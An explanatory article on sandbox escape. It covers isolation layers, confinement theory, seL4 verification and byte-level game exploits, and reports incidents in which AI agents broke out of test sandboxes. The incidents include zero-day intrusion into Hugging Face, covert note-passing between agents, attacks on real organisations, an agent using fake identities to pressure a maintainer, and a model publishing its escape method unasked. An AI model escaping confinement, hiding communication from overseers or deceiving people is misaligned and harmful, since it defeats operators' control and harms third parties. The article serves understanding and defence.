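# Sandbox escape: how confined programs, players and AI agents have broken out of their environments

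## Sandboxes, their boundaries and what counts as an escape

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what the program or agent inside it can read, change or contact. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes a system that runs an untrusted application with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that web browsers once downloaded and ran inside a page. An escape happens when something inside a sandbox reads, changes or contacts what the operator meant to keep from it.

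The word "sandbox" also has looser uses. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) notes that some AI researchers use it for a set-up in which a language model simulates the results of an agent's actions and no code runs. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) also applies the term to regulatory sandboxes and digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems). An escape in the security sense requires a technical barrier around something that actually runs.

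### What an AI agent is, and why people confine it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. The model only produces text. The software, called the harness or scaffold, sends the model a task and reads the reply. If the reply contains a command, the harness runs it on a computer and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished or the model cannot continue.

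*A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides the work among three computers. An inference server holds the model, a scaffold server runs the agent's loop, and an execution server holds the sandbox, where the agent's code runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation.

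The main reason to confine an agent is that nobody can list in advance the commands it will issue. *SideKernel* (2026) describes several risks: hostile text on a web page can redirect the agent (prompt injection), private data can leak, and the agent can install malware when the model invents a software package name that an attacker has registered. *SideKernel* also reports that most users of AI coding agents run no sandbox.

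Training a model to behave well doesn't remove the need for a sandbox. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, separates what a model decides from what happens once the decision reaches the operating system. A well-meaning model can still do damage if nothing limits its actions, and an attacker who has hijacked a model can't carry out a command that the operating system refuses. The resources at stake are files, running programs, the network, and any passwords or keys within reach.

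Testers have a further reason to use sandboxes, since they often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls sandboxes critical to this work because they let evaluators watch an agent's behaviour without real-world harm.

### The layers, from the inside out

A boundary is a mechanism that enforces one limit, and most sandboxes have several, one inside another. Each boundary has an attack surface, meaning everything outside it that responds to input from inside. NIST defines an attack surface as the set of points where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

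The innermost boundary is in the programming language. Code needs an interpreter or runtime, a program that reads the code and acts on it, and a restricted runtime offers no operation for opening arbitrary files or network connections. This separates the code from the program hosting it, but the two still share a process and usually its memory, so the operator must trust that the runtime has no bugs and that no permitted operation leads to a forbidden one. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes IronClaw, an agent system that runs the tools it calls directly in a runtime for WebAssembly, a portable code format, and gives them access to only a workspace folder. A sandbox works only if it controls every relevant effect, and tools that IronClaw reaches through a separate tool server don't pass through the runtime.

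The next boundary is the operating-system process, a running program with its own memory. Processes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and the network. Programs send it requests known as system calls. A process also has privileges, the actions that the system permits it to take, and an administrator or "root" account has nearly all of them. On Linux, namespaces can further restrict which files, processes and network connections a process can see, and a filter called seccomp can restrict which system calls it can make. The operator has to trust the kernel and whoever set the permissions.

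A container applies restrictions of this kind to a group of processes and gives them their own set of files. From inside, it looks like a separate machine, but all the containers on a host use the host's kernel, which is roughly 40 million lines of C according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*. They therefore share the kernel's network code, file caches and memory allocators, and a single bug in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet affects every container on the machine. The operator must also trust the software that starts the container, the host's configuration and the origin of the files inside. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) cites surveys covering more than 200 documented vulnerabilities across the hardware, kernel, runtime, orchestration and application layers of container systems.

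Some products fall between a container and a virtual machine. According to Kubernetes' *gVisor Isolation*, gVisor intercepts the application's system calls and handles them in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. This makes bugs in the host's kernel harder to reach, but the operator also has to trust gVisor.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including the kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. The virtual machine (the guest) still shares the physical processor and memory with the computer it runs on (the host), and it sends input to simulated devices such as disks and network cards, so the operator must trust the hypervisor, the code for those devices and the hardware. People also deliberately give guests access to parts of the host. Docker, a maker of container software, runs each coding agent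 in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, but the machine shares any host folder the user passes in. The agent can overwrite everything in that folder even if the hypervisor works correctly.

The outermost layer is the network filter, which allows traffic from the sandbox only to destinations on a permitted list. The operator has to trust the filter, each permitted service and whatever those services can contact in turn. Outbound access therefore means every network destination that code in the sandbox can reach, directly or through another service. OpenAI's test environment shows why indirect access matters. According to its technical report, OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container and supplied software packages through an internal service, so that containers would not contact public sites. However, the package service itself could reach the internet.

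Layers of confinement help most when a failure in one leaves the next intact. In its escape tests, AISI runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that breaks out of the container is still confined.

### Three events that headlines run together

Imagine a rare-books room whose readers may take nothing out and may not communicate with anyone while they are there.

One reader discovers that the door springs open if you lift the handle while turning it, because the lock has a defect that neither the library nor the locksmith knew about. This reader has broken a boundary through a flaw. A software flaw is called a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it when someone first exploits it. OpenAI's test agents used zero-days to reach the internet in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

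On another day the staff wrongly believe they have locked the fire exit, and a reader pushes it open and walks into the street. This is passing through a boundary left open, and the reader breaks nothing to do it. The cause is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves open a path the operator believed was closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports cases of this kind. Anthropic's Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant scores by breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner. They broke into the systems of three real organisations.

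Suppose a library lets readers order books by sending request slips to the stacks, and two readers start writing messages to each other on the backs. They are misusing a service they are allowed to use. The agents in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) did something similar on a larger scale. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, mainly to download tools, and one agent used it to invent online identities and press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI states that this was not a sandbox escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* makes the same distinction between its own cases, which involved misconfiguration, and AISI's, in which the access was deliberate.

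Under the definition used here, an agent escapes whether it exploits a flaw or uses a route left open, since in both cases it reaches something the operator meant to keep from it. Misuse of a permitted service may or may not be an escape. AISI had put no boundary between its agents and the internet, so reaching the internet was not an escape. But in May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents used their ordinary login for the package service to leave notes for one another, which OpenAI says they did "without exploiting a vulnerability". This was an escape even though every component worked as built, because OpenAI had meant most of its agents to stay isolated from each other. The definition therefore depends on what the operator intended, which operators don't always write down.

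Others define an escape more narrowly. Rashidi describes the rules for coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest. An entry had to exploit a vulnerability through a common use of the product. The rules excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode and manipulations of the model that crossed no security boundary. These rules are sensible for awarding prizes, but as a measure of harm they would miss a good deal. Anthropic's models used access that had been left open, and they still took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

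### Leaving the sandbox is not taking the weights

"The model escaped" can suggest that the model has copied itself somewhere else, which is a different event from a sandbox escape. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. The weights are on the inference server, while the agent's code runs elsewhere. In Redwood Research's example of a Claude agent on a laptop, the model runs in Anthropic's data centre while its commands run on the laptop, and code on the laptop is no better placed to break into the data centre than any outside hacker.

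Anthropic made the same distinction in April 2026 in the system card (a developer's published report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of the model had broken out of a secured sandbox computer and gained broad internet access. Anthropic added in a footnote that the sandbox was separate from the system holding the model's weights, and that the model had not demonstrated an ability to access the weights or any internal systems.

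The separation is a design choice, though, and some research may require weights on the execution server. An agent that writes code for the company's own servers might also get harmful changes deployed there. Redwood Research thinks this is probably the best route to the weights that doesn't need help from employees.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the online essay *but have the weights left the server* demanded that developers prove after every escape that no copy of the model had got out. Several commenters replied that the sandbox and the weights are on separate machines, so a sandbox escape is hardly evidence of stolen weights. Others answered that outsiders were only assuming this separation, and that OpenAI's agents had already moved from machine to machine inside the company. One commenter noted that even without the weights, the harness could leave and keep querying the model with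 stolen credentials. The separation does make stealing the weights a further and much harder step. Only records from the machines that hold the weights can show whether an agent took that step in a particular case.

### Ability, instruction and initiative

A model that can escape a sandbox when told to may not try to do so unasked. AISI tested models' ability to escape under instruction in 18 scenarios with weaknesses planted in the container system, and found that advanced models reliably got through common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so". These tests don't measure how often a model would look for a way out during other work.

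A model can also act partly on instructions and partly on its own initiative in the same episode. A simulated user told Mythos Preview to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge, and it did both. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Capture-the-flag exercises are harder to classify because the model is told to break into something and has to work out what is in scope. Anthropic's models were told to attack a fictional target and were wrongly assured that they were offline. The company saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. AISI's agents were not told to deceive anyone, but one of them tried deception to complete its task. A model shows initiative in this sense when it acts beyond its instructions, even if it has no wish to be free.

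The evidence on escapes helps with some of these questions more than others. Theory, such as the work on weird machines (unintended computers that appear when input drives a program outside its design), can show that an escape is possible but not how likely it is. Case histories from video games, virtual machines and containers show that skilled people have found ways out of real systems, often with years to search. A security report establishes that a particular version of a product had a particular flaw. Controlled tests measure what an AI model can do against weaknesses that the testers chose.

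The evidence for what models do unasked comes from a few incidents, mostly in tests with safeguards switched off. Anthropic's first review of old records found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it examined. In a later, wider search, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan, and the total came to four incidents. The scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so Claude would not have reviewed an escape that left no such sign.

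## Theory: why programs reach states their designers never planned

Computer scientists studied confinement decades before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a firm's accounts. Operating systems could already stop the program from opening unauthorized files. Lampson wanted to stop it from sending its owner the data the customer had given it. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer no evidence for a complaint.

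Lampson's standard was that "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data". Confinement may stop the program from working, but it must prevent leaks whatever the program tries. He listed the leaks he could think of and sorted them by the channel they use.

A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file in the owner's directory. A file lock is a less obvious example. If the system lets only one program at a time open a certain file, the confined program can hold it open or leave it closed, and an accomplice who tries to open it learns one bit per attempt. OpenAI's agents used a package service much like a storage channel when they left notes in it for one another.

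A legitimate channel is one the program needs to do its job. For example, the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can hide data in the amount. Restricting the bill's format cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

A covert channel, in Lampson's sense, is a channel that nobody meant to carry information at all. A program that alternates between calculating and using the disk changes how fast other programs run, and a second program can decode the pattern by timing its own work. The signal may be faint and slow, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the effect isn't zero. Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.

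Total isolation would stop these leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical because the program could not call the operating system. He therefore let a confined program call other programs if they are under the same restrictions or the customer trusts them. The customer has to trust the operating system, and its designers have to close every channel. For bills and system load, Lampson proposed that the customer decide what goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill from the vendor's published specifications, and the operating system holds the program to a set pace, slowing it down if necessary. If that takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how fast data leaks.

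Lampson argued that a designer could do this, but only with a complete list of channels, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously draw one up for a system of even moderate complexity. The leaks he listed can occur even in a system without bugs. Bugs create more ways out, and a separate body of theory deals with them.

### The intended machine and the real one

A program's state is everything it is storing at a given moment, and input moves it from one state to another. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, by the security researcher Thomas Dullien (2017), gives the standard account of how programs reach unplanned states. It describes the designer's plan as a finite-state machine, meaning a set of permitted states with rules for moving between them, though often nobody has written the plan down in full. The programmer writes software that makes a general-purpose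 computer imitate this machine, but the computer can enter far more states than the plan contains.

A simple music player with ten tracks might have a control memory that holds three on-off flags (playing, recording and locked) and a four-bit counter that selects a track. The flags have 8 combinations and the counter has 16 values, so the memory can hold 8 × 16 = 128 configurations. The rules allow a counter of 0 to 9 and at most one flag on at a time, which gives 10 counter values and 4 flag settings, or 40 intended configurations.

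If the programmer forgets the check that returns the counter to 0 after track 9, the counter runs on to 15. Its six extra values, each with four possible flag settings, make 24 more configurations reachable.

| Flags | Counter 0 to 9 | Counter 10 to 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most one on | 40, intended | 24, reachable without the limit |
| Two or more on | 40, still out of reach | 24, still out of reach |

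How much this matters depends on the rest of the program. Suppose the player also keeps a list of how often it has played each track, and adds one to the selected entry whenever someone presses play. With the counter at 10, it adds one to whatever is stored just after the list. The error goes unnoticed if that memory is unused, but if it holds the flags, repeated presses step them through all eight combinations, and the player can reach the remaining 64 configurations. It can now record while locked, even though the code that sets the flags is correct.

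Dullien divides the computer's states into three groups. Sane states correspond to something in the plan. Transitory states are half-finished steps between sane ones, such as when the player has switched a new flag on but not yet switched the old one off. They are harmless because, whatever the input, they lead to a sane state before the program outputs anything. All other states are weird states. Human error is probably the most common cause, but faulty hardware or a corrupted copy of the program can also produce them.

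A program in a weird state usually keeps running, applying its ordinary rules to data the programmer never anticipated. Each new input triggers another rule, so whoever supplies the input is choosing operations on a computer that nobody designed. Dullien calls this computer the weird machine. By his definition, an attacker exploits a flaw by bringing the program to a suitable sane state, pushing it into a weird one, and then sending inputs that make it violate a security property, which is a rule such as "only someone with the password can get the secret". An exploit is therefore a program whose instructions are inputs. Players of *Super Mario World* have written such programs with a game controller.

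### Input as a language

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces this idea back through the attacks of the 1990s. In a buffer overflow, input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory. The target's own copying routine puts the attacker's code there, and its own return instruction starts that code, though readers of the early descriptions tended to concentrate on the code itself. In 1997 a hacker known as Solar Designer showed that an attacker didn't need to bring any code, because the libraries loaded with the program already contained enough. Defences that only blocked foreign code could not stop this kind of attack. By the end of 2000, others had strung several borrowed pieces together, and one of them described a way to build "any program, or almost any program" like this.

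Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit as a proof by construction that a system can perform a computation its designers thought impossible. Other people can check the proof by running the exploit. A failed attempt proves much less, since a different sequence of inputs may still work.

The same circle of researchers proposed a remedy called language-theoretic security. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) applies the mathematics of formal languages to input checking. It treats a program's valid inputs as a language, and the code that checks input should accept only what belongs to that language. If the check lets other input through, the code behind it receives data it was not written to handle, which a talk by Sassaman, Bratus and Patterson (2011) describes as the birth of a "weird machine".

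A program can fully check inputs in a simple format, but some formats are so complex that no program can decide in every case whether an input is valid. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues relate this to Alan Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. A similar limit applies when two components read the same message. For simple formats, an algorithm can establish that both will interpret every message the same way. Above a certain complexity, the question is undecidable, and Bratus and colleagues conclude that programmers are unlikely to solve it however much effort they put in. This matters for sandboxes because a network filter and the server behind it both read the same requests. If they interpret a request differently, the filter can approve it as one thing and the server can carry it out as another.

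The practical advice is to keep input formats simple and to check the whole input before acting on any of it. This removes many routes into weird states but not all of them. In the music player, for example, every button press is valid input, so a check would not reject any of them.

### One program, two versions and a flipped bit

Dullien also asks whether a program can stay secure after its memory has been corrupted. His example is a small program that stores secrets. A user sends it a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If the password is new, the program stores the pair, up to a limit of 5,000 pairs. If it already holds that password, it outputs the matching secret and deletes the pair.

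Dullien defines security through a game. An attacker exchanges messages with the program, a defender stores a random password and secret, and the attacker continues. The program is secure if the attacker's chance of obtaining the secret is no better than guessing, which means at most the number of attempts divided by 2³² (about 4.3 billion). Dullien also lets the attacker pause the program once, at any moment after the defender has stored the secret, and flip any single bit of memory. The attacker cannot change the seven memory cells that stand for the processor's registers.

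The program comes in two versions that do the same job. One stores password-secret pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning. The other, more efficient version uses linked lists, in which each record holds a password, a secret and a pointer (the memory address of the next record).

The attacker beats the linked-list version with one flipped bit and otherwise ordinary requests. They first store and withdraw pairs until one of their own records sits just before the defender's. They then flip one bit in a pointer so that it points one cell too far, and the program starts reading the attacker's record one cell late. It treats the attacker's secret as a password, the record's pointer as a secret, and the defender's password as a pointer. When the attacker submits their own secret as a password, the program deletes the misread record and, as part of its normal bookkeeping, writes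 a memory address over the defender's password. The attacker can predict that address, so they submit it as the new password and receive the defender's secret.

The array version has no pointers. Each cell holds either a password or a secret, depending on its position. According to Dullien, one flip can only change a password or a secret, turn either into zero, or make two stored passwords identical. For each case, he shows that an attacker without the flip could get the same output through ordinary requests.

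Suppose the flip changes a secret whose password the attacker knows. An ordinary attacker could withdraw that pair and store it again with the changed secret. To put it back in the same slot, they might have to fill up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and empty them afterwards, which takes up to 9,998 requests. If the flip changes the defender's password instead, the attacker knows the new password no better than the old one. In all cases 10,000 extra requests are enough, so the flip helps the attacker at most as much as about 10,000 more guesses out of 4.3 billion.

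The array version is safe but can be slow, because the program may have to search all 5,000 slots for each request. The proof covers only a 45-line program and an attacker who can flip one bit. Still, it shows that two programs with the same intended behaviour can differ completely in what an attacker gains from an error. In the linked-list attack, the program never runs an instruction out of order, so control-flow integrity, a defence that checks only the order of execution, would not detect the theft.

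### Unintended states that are no use to an attacker

The array version also shows that a weird state can be harmless. The flip that makes two passwords identical and the flip that turns a secret into zero both put the program into a weird state, but neither helps the attacker. A count of unintended states, like the 24 in the music player, is therefore a poor measure of risk. An attacker needs a state they can reach, inputs that do something useful there, and a security property that those inputs can break.

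Dullien nevertheless holds that programs that resist exploitation are the exception when an attacker has enough time to prepare. His paper proves only that one small program is exploitable and another is not, and the general claim rests on the experience of people who write exploits. He gives a good reason to take their experience seriously, which is that it is hard to show that a program is safe. A defender would have to prove that no sequence of inputs does harm, on a machine with an unknown number of states and instructions that nobody designed or documented.

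### What the seL4 proofs cover

Engineers can avoid this difficulty through formal verification, which means proving that the program never enters a weird state. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel that leaves file systems, network code and device drivers to run outside it as ordinary programs. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, it has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, about a thousandth of the size of a typical mainstream kernel.

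The seL4 developers finished their central proof in July 2009. According to the project, it shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires "and nothing more", and a computer has checked every step. If the proof's assumptions hold, no input can drive the verified code into what Dullien calls a weird state. For some configurations, further proofs extend this result to the compiled machine code. Other proofs show that the kernel can prevent one application from changing another's data, interfering with its resources or obtaining its confidential information. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026.

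The project reports that it has found no functional-correctness defects in the kernel's verified code since 2009, but has found small defects in every class of unverified code. This record comes from the developers themselves, but the contrast is hard to explain unless the proofs are preventing defects.

A proof holds only if its assumptions are true. *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the assumptions behind seL4's proofs. The developers assume that three parts of the code are correct: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly (on Arm), 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the code that manages the processor's caches. They also assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, and that devices able to write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved.

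Some of these assumptions have failed. The release notes for version 16.0.0, published by seL4 (2026) in July, describe a flaw in cache maintenance that could let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system. The flaw affected verified configurations for 32-bit Arm processors because the proof assumes that cache maintenance works correctly. Heiser had written in March that the verification ruled out kernel crashes, given the proof's assumptions.

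The same release fixed a flaw that let a malicious guest escape its virtual machine and, working with a malicious program that managed it, run code of its choice inside the kernel. Only unverified x86-64 configurations had the flaw, so anyone running one of those configurations had no proof that seL4 would confine a guest. For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, seL4's developers audited code that the proofs don't cover even in verified configurations, and they thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems they fixed.

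The seL4 proofs also don't cover hardware faults. Heiser says "all bets are off" in cases such as Rowhammer, where a program accesses memory so intensively that it flips bits in cells it isn't allowed to access. Dullien proved that his array version survives a similar attack that flips a bit, but his proof covers 45 lines, while the seL4 proofs cover a whole kernel.

The operator also has to configure the system correctly. The proof that applications can't alter each other's data holds only if nobody has given them write access to each other. The proof about secrets applies only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. As of March 2026, the verification covered seL4 only when it ran on a single processor core.

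### Timing, and Lampson's covert channel again

The confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but leaves out timing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains how two programs with entirely separate memory can still communicate. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast caches. When one program fills a cache with its own data, the next program runs more slowly because its data is no longer there. The sender transmits a message by choosing which memory to use, and the receiver reads it by timing its own memory accesses. This is the same kind of leak as Lampson's disk-and-calculation signal, but it uses the cache instead of the disk.

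To close the channel, the kernel must divide each cache between the programs or clear it whenever it switches from one to the other. After clearing it, the kernel must wait until a fixed time before starting the next program, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. In 1973, Lampson suggested slowing programs down for the same purpose. But according to Sison, earlier tests at his university found that the x86 and Arm processors tested had no instruction for clearing much of this internal memory, so some channels could not be closed. A research processor built on the open RISC-V design now has the missing features. The proof that seL4 can block timing leaks was still under way in September, according to a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026).

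### Who wrote down the intention?

Every proof of this kind checks a program against a specification, so it can't reveal a mistake in the specification itself. Sison reports that nobody has yet fully proved that seL4's formal specification matches its reference manual, which describes each system call in English and which application developers rely on. Proofs for some important cases were almost complete in July 2026.

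Most software has no formal specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines bugs in which a program breaks the implicit rules of how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Dullien's linked-list program similarly reveals the defender's secret without crashing.

The other barrier has been the labor that proofs require. Heiser reports that the original seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. He adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. AI is now reducing that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries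 and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. These properties were weaker than those proved for seL4. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes them as guarantees that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error. They apply to 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux.

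## Case histories from video games

A player can affect an old games console only by pressing buttons, and the game determines what each press does. Players have nevertheless used button presses to run their own programs on these consoles. This is arbitrary code execution, where the person who supplies a program's input also chooses the instructions it runs. Nobody designed these games as sandboxes, but players have documented their break-ins step by step, which attackers of other systems seldom do.

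The break-ins are possible because a console stores positions, scores and instructions all as numbers. The number 76, for example, may be an object's position on the screen, but if a Super Nintendo's processor reads it as an instruction, the processor jumps to another address. A speedrunner (someone who tries to finish games as fast as possible) told Digital Trends that code execution in any game requires "fine-tuned control over some region of memory", so that the data there can imitate code, and a way to make the processor start running that data.

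### Super Mario World

In *Super Mario World*, a 1990 game for the Super Nintendo, Mario rides a dinosaur called Yoshi, who eats objects with his tongue. Yoshi normally can't eat a Chargin' Chuck, an enemy dressed as an American football player. In January 2015, the speedrunner SethBling made him eat one and reached the end credits in 5 minutes and 59.6 seconds. Hackaday explains the steps:

1. The player moves objects to exact places in an early level. The game keeps their horizontal positions in a table, which now contains numbers the player has chosen.
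2. Yoshi starts to eat a coin, and Mario jumps off and collects the same coin at the same moment. The coin is gone, but the game still has a record that Yoshi is holding whatever occupies the coin's slot in memory.
3. A Chuck appears and takes the empty slot, so the game treats the Chuck as the object in Yoshi's mouth.
4. The Chuck's data mark it as a power-up, an item that gives Mario new abilities, and the game tries to apply its effect. The programmers never wrote one, so the processor jumps to an address that holds no normal game code.
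5. From there the processor ends up running the table of positions as instructions. SethBling's positions spell out a jump to the credits.

The game mistakenly marks the Chuck as a power-up, but this is normally harmless because a second mark prevents Yoshi from eating it. The coin trick puts the Chuck in Yoshi's mouth without his tongue touching it, which bypasses the second mark. After that, the objects in the level act as the program of a weird machine.

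An earlier run used a different glitch to make the game treat an object as an instruction. In *Submission #3957* to an online archive of speedruns, Masterjun (2013) made the game create an object of type 250, which it never normally uses. The game looked for that object's code in the wrong place and started running the table it uses to draw objects as if it were code. Each entry in the table begins with the object's horizontal position, its vertical position and the number of its picture. Masterjun placed a P-switch, a button that Mario can carry, so that these three bytes of its entry also formed an instruction. The first row below gives the bytes in hexadecimal (base 16).

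| Byte | 4C | 18 | 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As part of a P-switch | Horizontal position 76 | Vertical position 24 | Picture number 66 |
| As an instruction | Jump to an address | Second half of the address | First half of the address |

The processor therefore jumps to address 4218, where the console stores the players' button presses, and runs them as instructions. Masterjun's four controllers could supply only eight bytes at a time, but the simplest program for starting the credits needed eleven, so he added an instruction that makes the processor wait for the next set of button presses.

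The trick began with a credits glitch that players had found by early 2012. According to Masterjun, a player called antaasas made the first run to use it, but that run depended on a bug in the emulator (software that imitates the console on an ordinary computer). Masterjun's own version also worked on a real Super Nintendo. The difference matters because an escape from a simulated machine may exploit a flaw in the simulation rather than in the system it imitates.

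In January 2014, Masterjun and others used the same opening for a live demonstration at the charity event Awesome Games Done Quick. TASBot's *AGDQ 2014* describes how a device emulating eight controllers sent the console 48 bytes per frame, or about every sixtieth of a second. The console read two bytes from each controller three times per frame. The bytes contained a menu and playable versions of *Pong* and *Snake*. The team finished the run 22 hours before the show.

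The Chuck trick came next. A runner called Jeffw356 first pulled it off on an emulator, and SethBling was the first to do it on a console, according to the A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes*. SethBling later cut his time to under 55 seconds, according to Kotaku Australia's *People Can Now Beat Super Mario World In Less Than A Minute*. For that run he plugged in four controllers and left certain buttons held down, which supplied part of the code.

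A tool-assisted run from June 2019 reached the credits in 41.68 seconds. Its makers chose the button presses frame by frame in an emulator, then played back the finished list. In *Submission #6432*, Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019) explain what happens after the Chuck sends the processor to the wrong address. No memory is connected there, so the processor receives whatever number was last on its data lines and runs it as an instruction. The first leftover number, 01, forms an instruction that reads from a location that depends on Yoshi's position, and this read leaves a new number on the lines. The next instruction reads from an address set by the controller buttons, so the player can choose what the processor receives after that.

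The processor then executes several hundred meaningless instructions before it reaches the controller data. It gets that far partly because one of the console's hardware registers happens to produce an instruction that stops interrupts from diverting it. Doomsday31415 and colleagues call this a "miracle". Their final program takes three frames of button presses. They also wrote two-frame versions, but these worked only on the emulator.

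### Pokémon and the list that didn't end

The first *Pokémon* games, for the Game Boy, have a simpler flaw. They store the player's bag as a list of up to 20 items, with one byte for each item's type and one for its quantity. Another byte counts the items in the list. Bulbapedia's *Item underflow* describes how players push that count below zero. They use a duplication glitch to bring the count to 0 while the bag still holds a drink, then give the drink to a guard. The game subtracts 1 from 0, and because a byte can't hold a negative number, the count becomes 255.

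The menu now scrolls through 255 items. The last 235 are really 470 bytes of other data, including the player's money and location and the rival's name. Players can rewrite this data by swapping or throwing away the supposed items, for example to move themselves straight to the end of the game.

According to Bulbapedia, this is not yet code execution, since the player can change data but can't make the processor run it. In *Pokemon Yellow Total Control Hack*, McIntyre found a way to do both. He used a different method to corrupt the item list, restarting the game while it was saving. The overlong list let him change a function pointer, the stored address of a routine that the game regularly runs to check for poison and do other maintenance. He replaced the address with that of his own program, and he says the takeover would have been impossible without this pointer.

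McIntyre wrote the program by buying items in a department store inside the game and arranging them in order in the character's storage. For example, the bytes 62 and 16, which begin a routine for reading the buttons, are also the game's record of 16 lemonades. The program took about 92 bytes, and roughly half of them served only to make the sequence a valid list of items.

This first program could read only four buttons and store half a byte per frame, but that was enough for McIntyre to enter a better program that read all the buttons. He used that one to enter a third, and finally loaded a picture and music.

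*Pokémon Plays Twitch*, by Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter, describes the video game case that comes closest to a sandbox escape. The team ran *Pokémon Red* in a Super Game Boy, an adapter that plays Game Boy games on a Super Nintendo. They reset the console partway through a save, which left the game with a count of 255 Pokémon. The game uses checksums to detect corruption in most of its saved data, but they don't cover the byte that stores this count. By swapping Pokémon and throwing away items, the team wrote a small program inside the Game Boy game. The program then used the adapter's documented commands, which were meant for ordinary use, to break into the Super Nintendo's memory and take over the console. At a charity event in 2015, the console displayed live messages from an internet chat room.

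### Ocarina of Time and the rock that was no longer there

*The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a 1998 game for the Nintendo 64, has a use-after-free bug, a flaw common in other software. A program with this bug deletes an object, reuses its memory for something else, and keeps using the old address.

When the hero, Link, lifts a rock, the game stores the rock's memory address so that it can move the rock with his hands. If the player enters a new area while the rock is off screen, the game deletes the rock but keeps the address. As Link walks on, apparently carrying nothing, the game continues to write his position and angle to the memory where the rock used to be, overwriting whatever it has since loaded there.

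ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Overview* sorts the effects into three levels. At the first level, the player changes an object's data, such as the contents of a treasure chest. At the second, the player changes a function pointer so that the game runs a different piece of its own code. At the third, the player alters the game's code or supplies new code.

The second level reuses code already in the program, as Solar Designer's 1997 attack did. A ban on running data as code would have stopped SethBling from running his table of positions, but it would not stop this method. In *Ocarina of Time*, players use it to get nearly every item at the start of the game.

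A tool-assisted run on the archive TASVideos reaches the third level and finishes the game in 6 minutes and 37.33 seconds. The players load and unload parts of the forest in a set order until a piece of the game's code sits where the rock used to be in memory. Link then drops the absent rock while facing within a range of about a quarter of a degree, and his angle changes an instruction in that code. The changed instruction sends the processor to two neighbouring numbers, which store the directions in which Link last moved and last aimed. The players choose these directions so that the two numbers together form one valid instruction, a jump to the controller data. Six frames of button presses then start the credits.

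### Flaws that lasted for decades

Players saw signs of the *Ocarina of Time* flaw long before they understood it. According to TASVideos, someone noticed similar behaviour in 2007, but nothing came of it. In October 2019 another player saw an object turn into a door while Link's boomerang was carrying it. By then the community had much better tools for examining the game's memory. Players found a way to change the contents of chests in two weeks, ran the first code two weeks later, and gained complete control after another month.

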